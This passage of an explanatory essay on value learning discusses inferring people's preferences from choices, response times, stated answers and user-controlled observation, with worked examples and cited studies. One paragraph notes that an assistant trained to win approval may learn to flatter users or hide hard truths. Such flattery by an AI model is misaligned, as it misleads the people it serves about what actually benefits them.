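This could extend a record of behaviour to situations it doesn't cover, but it requires knowledge of what people believe and what they value for its own sake. A machine can't tell from the vaccination alone whether Miriam wants to avoid flu or likes injections, just as it couldn't tell whether the canteen customer wanted fruit or wanted to stay alert in the afternoon. In Miriam's case, general knowledge of people makes the first explanation far more plausible, and text can supply much of that knowledge.

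The method should work best for disasters, which threaten almost everything people care about. It is less informative about something like a drug that removes grief, because the drug would serve some of a person's values and damage others, and the person may never have had to weigh those values against each other. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do about values that depend on false beliefs. He asks whether it should help someone smoke if they like smoking only because they think it is harmless.

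People can add more structure by naming the relevant values in advance. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the machine starts with a list of value names, learns how well different actions serve each one, then infers how much weight each person gives each value. In one of the paper's two simulated tests, which involved choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's, the weights were hard to learn because the values were correlated. If the quickest route is usually also the most economical, a driver who takes it reveals little about whether they care more about speed or economy.

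### What hesitation reveals

People usually decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they find it hard to choose. Shops and websites can record response times without asking anyone anything, so they are one addition that is compatible with passive observation.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) uses response times to avoid the usual assumption that random variation in preferences is symmetric. Without that assumption, we can't conclude from choices alone that someone who takes cake on 60% of days prefers it on average, because they may want cake only slightly more on most days and want fruit much more on the others.

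Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example in which that assumption leads to the wrong answer. Someone repeatedly chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20, and their attitude to risk changes from day to day. They take the certain payment 60% of the time, but on average they value the gamble more, by about 0.05. This is because they sometimes prefer the gamble by as much as 2.31 but never prefer the certain payment by more than 0.83.

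To avoid this error, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues look at how the choices build up over time. If p is the share of lunches at which the customer takes cake, the record reveals a preference for cake when, for every time limit t,

F(fruit, t) ≤ p/(1 − p) × F(cake, t)

F(cake, t) is the fraction of cake choices that the customer makes within t seconds, and F(fruit, t) is the same for fruit. In other words, whatever time limit we set, the customer must have chosen cake within it at least as often as fruit. Here are two customers who each take cake at 60 of 100 lunches:

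| Decisions made within | First customer: cake | First customer: fruit | Second customer: cake | Second customer: fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 seconds | 35 | 15 | 20 | 32 |
| 4 seconds | 50 | 30 | 45 | 38 |
| Any time | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

The first customer prefers cake, because cake is ahead at every limit. The second customer's quickest decisions favour fruit, which suggests that they want it badly on some days, so the test is inconclusive. It would also be inconclusive for the gamble, because the gamble is ahead among the quickest choices but the certain payment is ahead in total.

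If the variation is symmetric, response times can even reveal preferences between options that someone has never compared. Suppose a customer chooses ice cream over cake after a long hesitation, but chooses ice cream over fruit at once. This suggests that the customer values cake closer to ice cream than they do fruit, and that they would choose cake over fruit.

Response times may also help when a record combines the choices of people with different tastes. Suppose 70% of customers prefer fruit by 1 and 30% prefer cake by 4. On average they prefer cake by 0.5, but under the noisily rational rule only 48% of their choices are cake. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover the average preference using response times, even if each person is anonymous and chooses only once.

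They use the *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. A stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster. If v is the strength of the preference and b is now the height of the threshold, then

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

average time = b × tanh(bv) / v

With b = 0.5, the first formula reduces to the noisily rational rule, and the customers who prefer cake by 4 decide in about half the time the others take. The method gives more weight to quick decisions, and so to these customers. On data about choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, the method did as well as a version that knew the threshold in advance, while a method that used only choices remained biased.

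*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same model of decisions to reach a similar conclusion about individuals. A system that sees only which of two options people pick can't adapt correctly to every new kind of person, but one that also sees response times can.

Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same threshold. If some people are hasty, the method will treat them as having strong preferences and give them too much influence. The model can also go wrong when it compares different kinds of decision. Suppose someone picks one dessert over another 70% of the time, and one job over another 70% of the time, but takes 100 times as long over the jobs. If each kind of decision can have its own threshold, the formulas imply that the difference between the jobs matters a tenth as much as the difference between the desserts. The model gives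 this result because it assumes that people can judge jobs as clearly as desserts.

Response times don't reveal systematic biases. A customer tempted by the sight of cake may grab it immediately, and a machine that treats fast choices as strong preferences would conclude that they strongly prefer it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mention that impulsive tendencies complicate the relationship between speed and preference. On a social media feed, where impulse is the main worry, a quick click could be worse evidence of preference than a slow one.

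### When words and actions disagree

Asking people what they want provides evidence with different biases. Suppose the canteen customer takes cake at the counter on 70% of days, but asks for it on only 34% of days when someone inquires the evening before. If D is their real preference for cake, t is the bias at the counter and s is the bias in their answers, then with the noise level fixed at 1 as before,

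D + t = 0.85

D + s = −0.65

Subtracting one from the other gives t − s = 1.5, so the customer's answers, their choices at the counter, or both must be biased. The lunches alone could not have shown this. But the difference doesn't show which is biased. The customer may prefer fruit and be giving in to temptation, if the answers are unbiased, or prefer cake and want to sound sensible, if the choices are.

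A third source, such as their ratings after the meal, would add another equation but also another unknown bias. The unknowns will outnumber the equations by one, however many sources there are, unless someone assumes that a particular source is unbiased or that the biases are related in a known way.

Some assumptions of this kind are easy to defend. The cake's position on tomorrow's counter can't tempt someone answering at home. A customer who orders privately and gets what they order also has less reason to give an answer that sounds good. So if disagreement appears only when the cake is at eye level, the position is probably the cause.

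But a private order can still be biased by how hungry people are when they place it, even if the food is out of view. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Even when the delivery time was the same, workers were more likely to order something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier.

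People's judgements of their own lives have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. According to Infante and colleagues, people asked how satisfied they are with life give too much weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about. Their answers are still useful, but a machine needs a model of how people answer questions as well as how they make choices.

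The essay *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests assuming that what people say and what they do should mostly agree, with rules for the cases where they don't. For example, a machine might use someone's actions to learn which music they enjoy, but use their words to learn whether they want to give up smoking. Somebody has to write these rules, but they could cover many decisions at once and be debated publicly.

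Comparisons and corrections can also cover situations missing from the record. A machine can describe two holidays that nobody has taken and ask a person which is better. If it makes a plan, the person can point out what is wrong with it, as Harriet could veto the expensive hotel.

### Observation that the person controls

*Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining observation with correction. In *cooperative observation*, a personal assistant learns from records that its user chooses to share, such as a diary or calendar. The user judges its help, corrects its mistakes and decides what it may see next. For example, they might add their health data after the assistant makes useful plans, or cut off its access after a bad one.

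The framework includes a limit on how well any assistant can adapt to its user:

I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H)

S is the user's situation, including their goals; H is everything the assistant has observed about the user; and A is what the assistant does. I measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that an assistant's actions can't depend on facts about its user that can't be inferred from its observations. A better model can make better use of H, but it can't add information about this particular user.

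The two students who kept rereading their notes are an extreme example. They made the same choices with the same probabilities, but only one was misjudging what worked. A record of those choices contains 0 bits of information about which student is which, so an assistant that sees only the record can't tailor its advice to each of them. If the two kinds of student are equally common, and asking about their exam results identifies the right kind 90% of the time, the answer provides about 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to tell them apart with certainty.

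The limit doesn't guarantee that the assistant will use the information well. A machine that always brought cake to people who wanted fruit, and fruit to people who wanted cake, would have the highest possible I(S; A). Talebirad and colleagues make the general point that an action can depend on a person's situation without helping them.

Talebirad and colleagues also distinguish immediate approval from the benefit that someone recognises later, on reflection. An assistant trained to win approval may learn to flatter people or avoid telling them hard truths. If people keep using the assistant or share more data with it, that is only weak evidence that it benefits them, as with long visits to a social media feed. They call extra access cooperative only if the user controls it and recognises the benefit on reflection. The assistant can't observe that benefit at the time, so it still has to estimate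 it.

Talebirad and colleagues' evidence comes from one of them, who used a prototype called Organizm from January to June 2026. The number of daily logs fell from 24 in January to 9 in February, then rose to 31 in May and was 30 in June. The user gradually added a calendar, a list of deadlines and financial records, and corrected the system when it left out a recurring expense. This pattern would be expected if useful help encouraged the user to share more, but a researcher writing about the system has other reasons to keep using it. The researchers say they can't identify causes or draw general conclusions from this record. They propose testing the same model with different amounts of personal information to measure how much each source improves its help.

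Organizm relies mainly on what its user reports. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh et al., 2025) describes a system closer to passive observation. It records what someone does on a computer, for example through screenshots, and makes guesses about them, each with a confidence level. From messages to a friend, it might infer that the person is preparing for a wedding. This takes less effort than keeping a diary and captures things people wouldn't think to report. But a diary is better evidence of what someone intended to do, and a system with both could detect when they differ.

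### A broad prior and a few answers

A machine could use passive records to learn what people usually want, which mistakes they often make and what tends to cause what. Normative assumptions would determine which influences on behaviour count as mistakes, and the machine would learn what is particular to one person or new to everybody by interacting with people. Russell similarly proposes that a machine form a prior from books and refine it through contact with individuals.

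There is a good case that observation with small additions would be enough in practice. Such additions can make a large difference, as survey answers did for Meta's recommendations and the assumption that people plan well did in Shah and colleagues' gridworlds. Many decisions, such as the one about the $3 mug, don't depend on the remaining ambiguities, and a machine can ask people about any that affect a decision.

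A machine could also allow for errors in what it has learned by optimising less aggressively. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* mentions *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the highest-scoring few per cent of actions. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 gets the top score only because the machine has misunderstood what people want. A machine that always takes the highest score will choose that plan every time, while one that picks at random from the top 10% will choose it one time in 100. The hope is to find a description of people's values that is good enough, even if it isn't exactly right.

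The objection to these additions is that they hand part of the problem back to people instead of solving it. Someone still has to decide which conditions make a choice suspect, and whether to trust the diary or the lunch. Making the machine uncertain about human values doesn't avoid this. According to the essay, once the machine has learned everything it can, it will average over the remaining possibilities and maximise the result, so it still pursues a single function that may be wrong.

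Interaction also works best when people can understand what they are judging and correct it afterwards. De Font-Reaulx argues that the more a machine can do, the more outcomes it needs to evaluate correctly, including some that nobody has experienced. People could give an opinion on a proposed city or a drug that removes grief, but they would be guessing about a life they had never led.

People may also still be working out what they want. A reader of the essay asked whether a machine could therefore treat the values it learns as provisional. The author replied that it might be enough for the machine to be uncertain and to expect people to make systematic mistakes, but agreed that the problem looked hard and that existing research had not tackled it.
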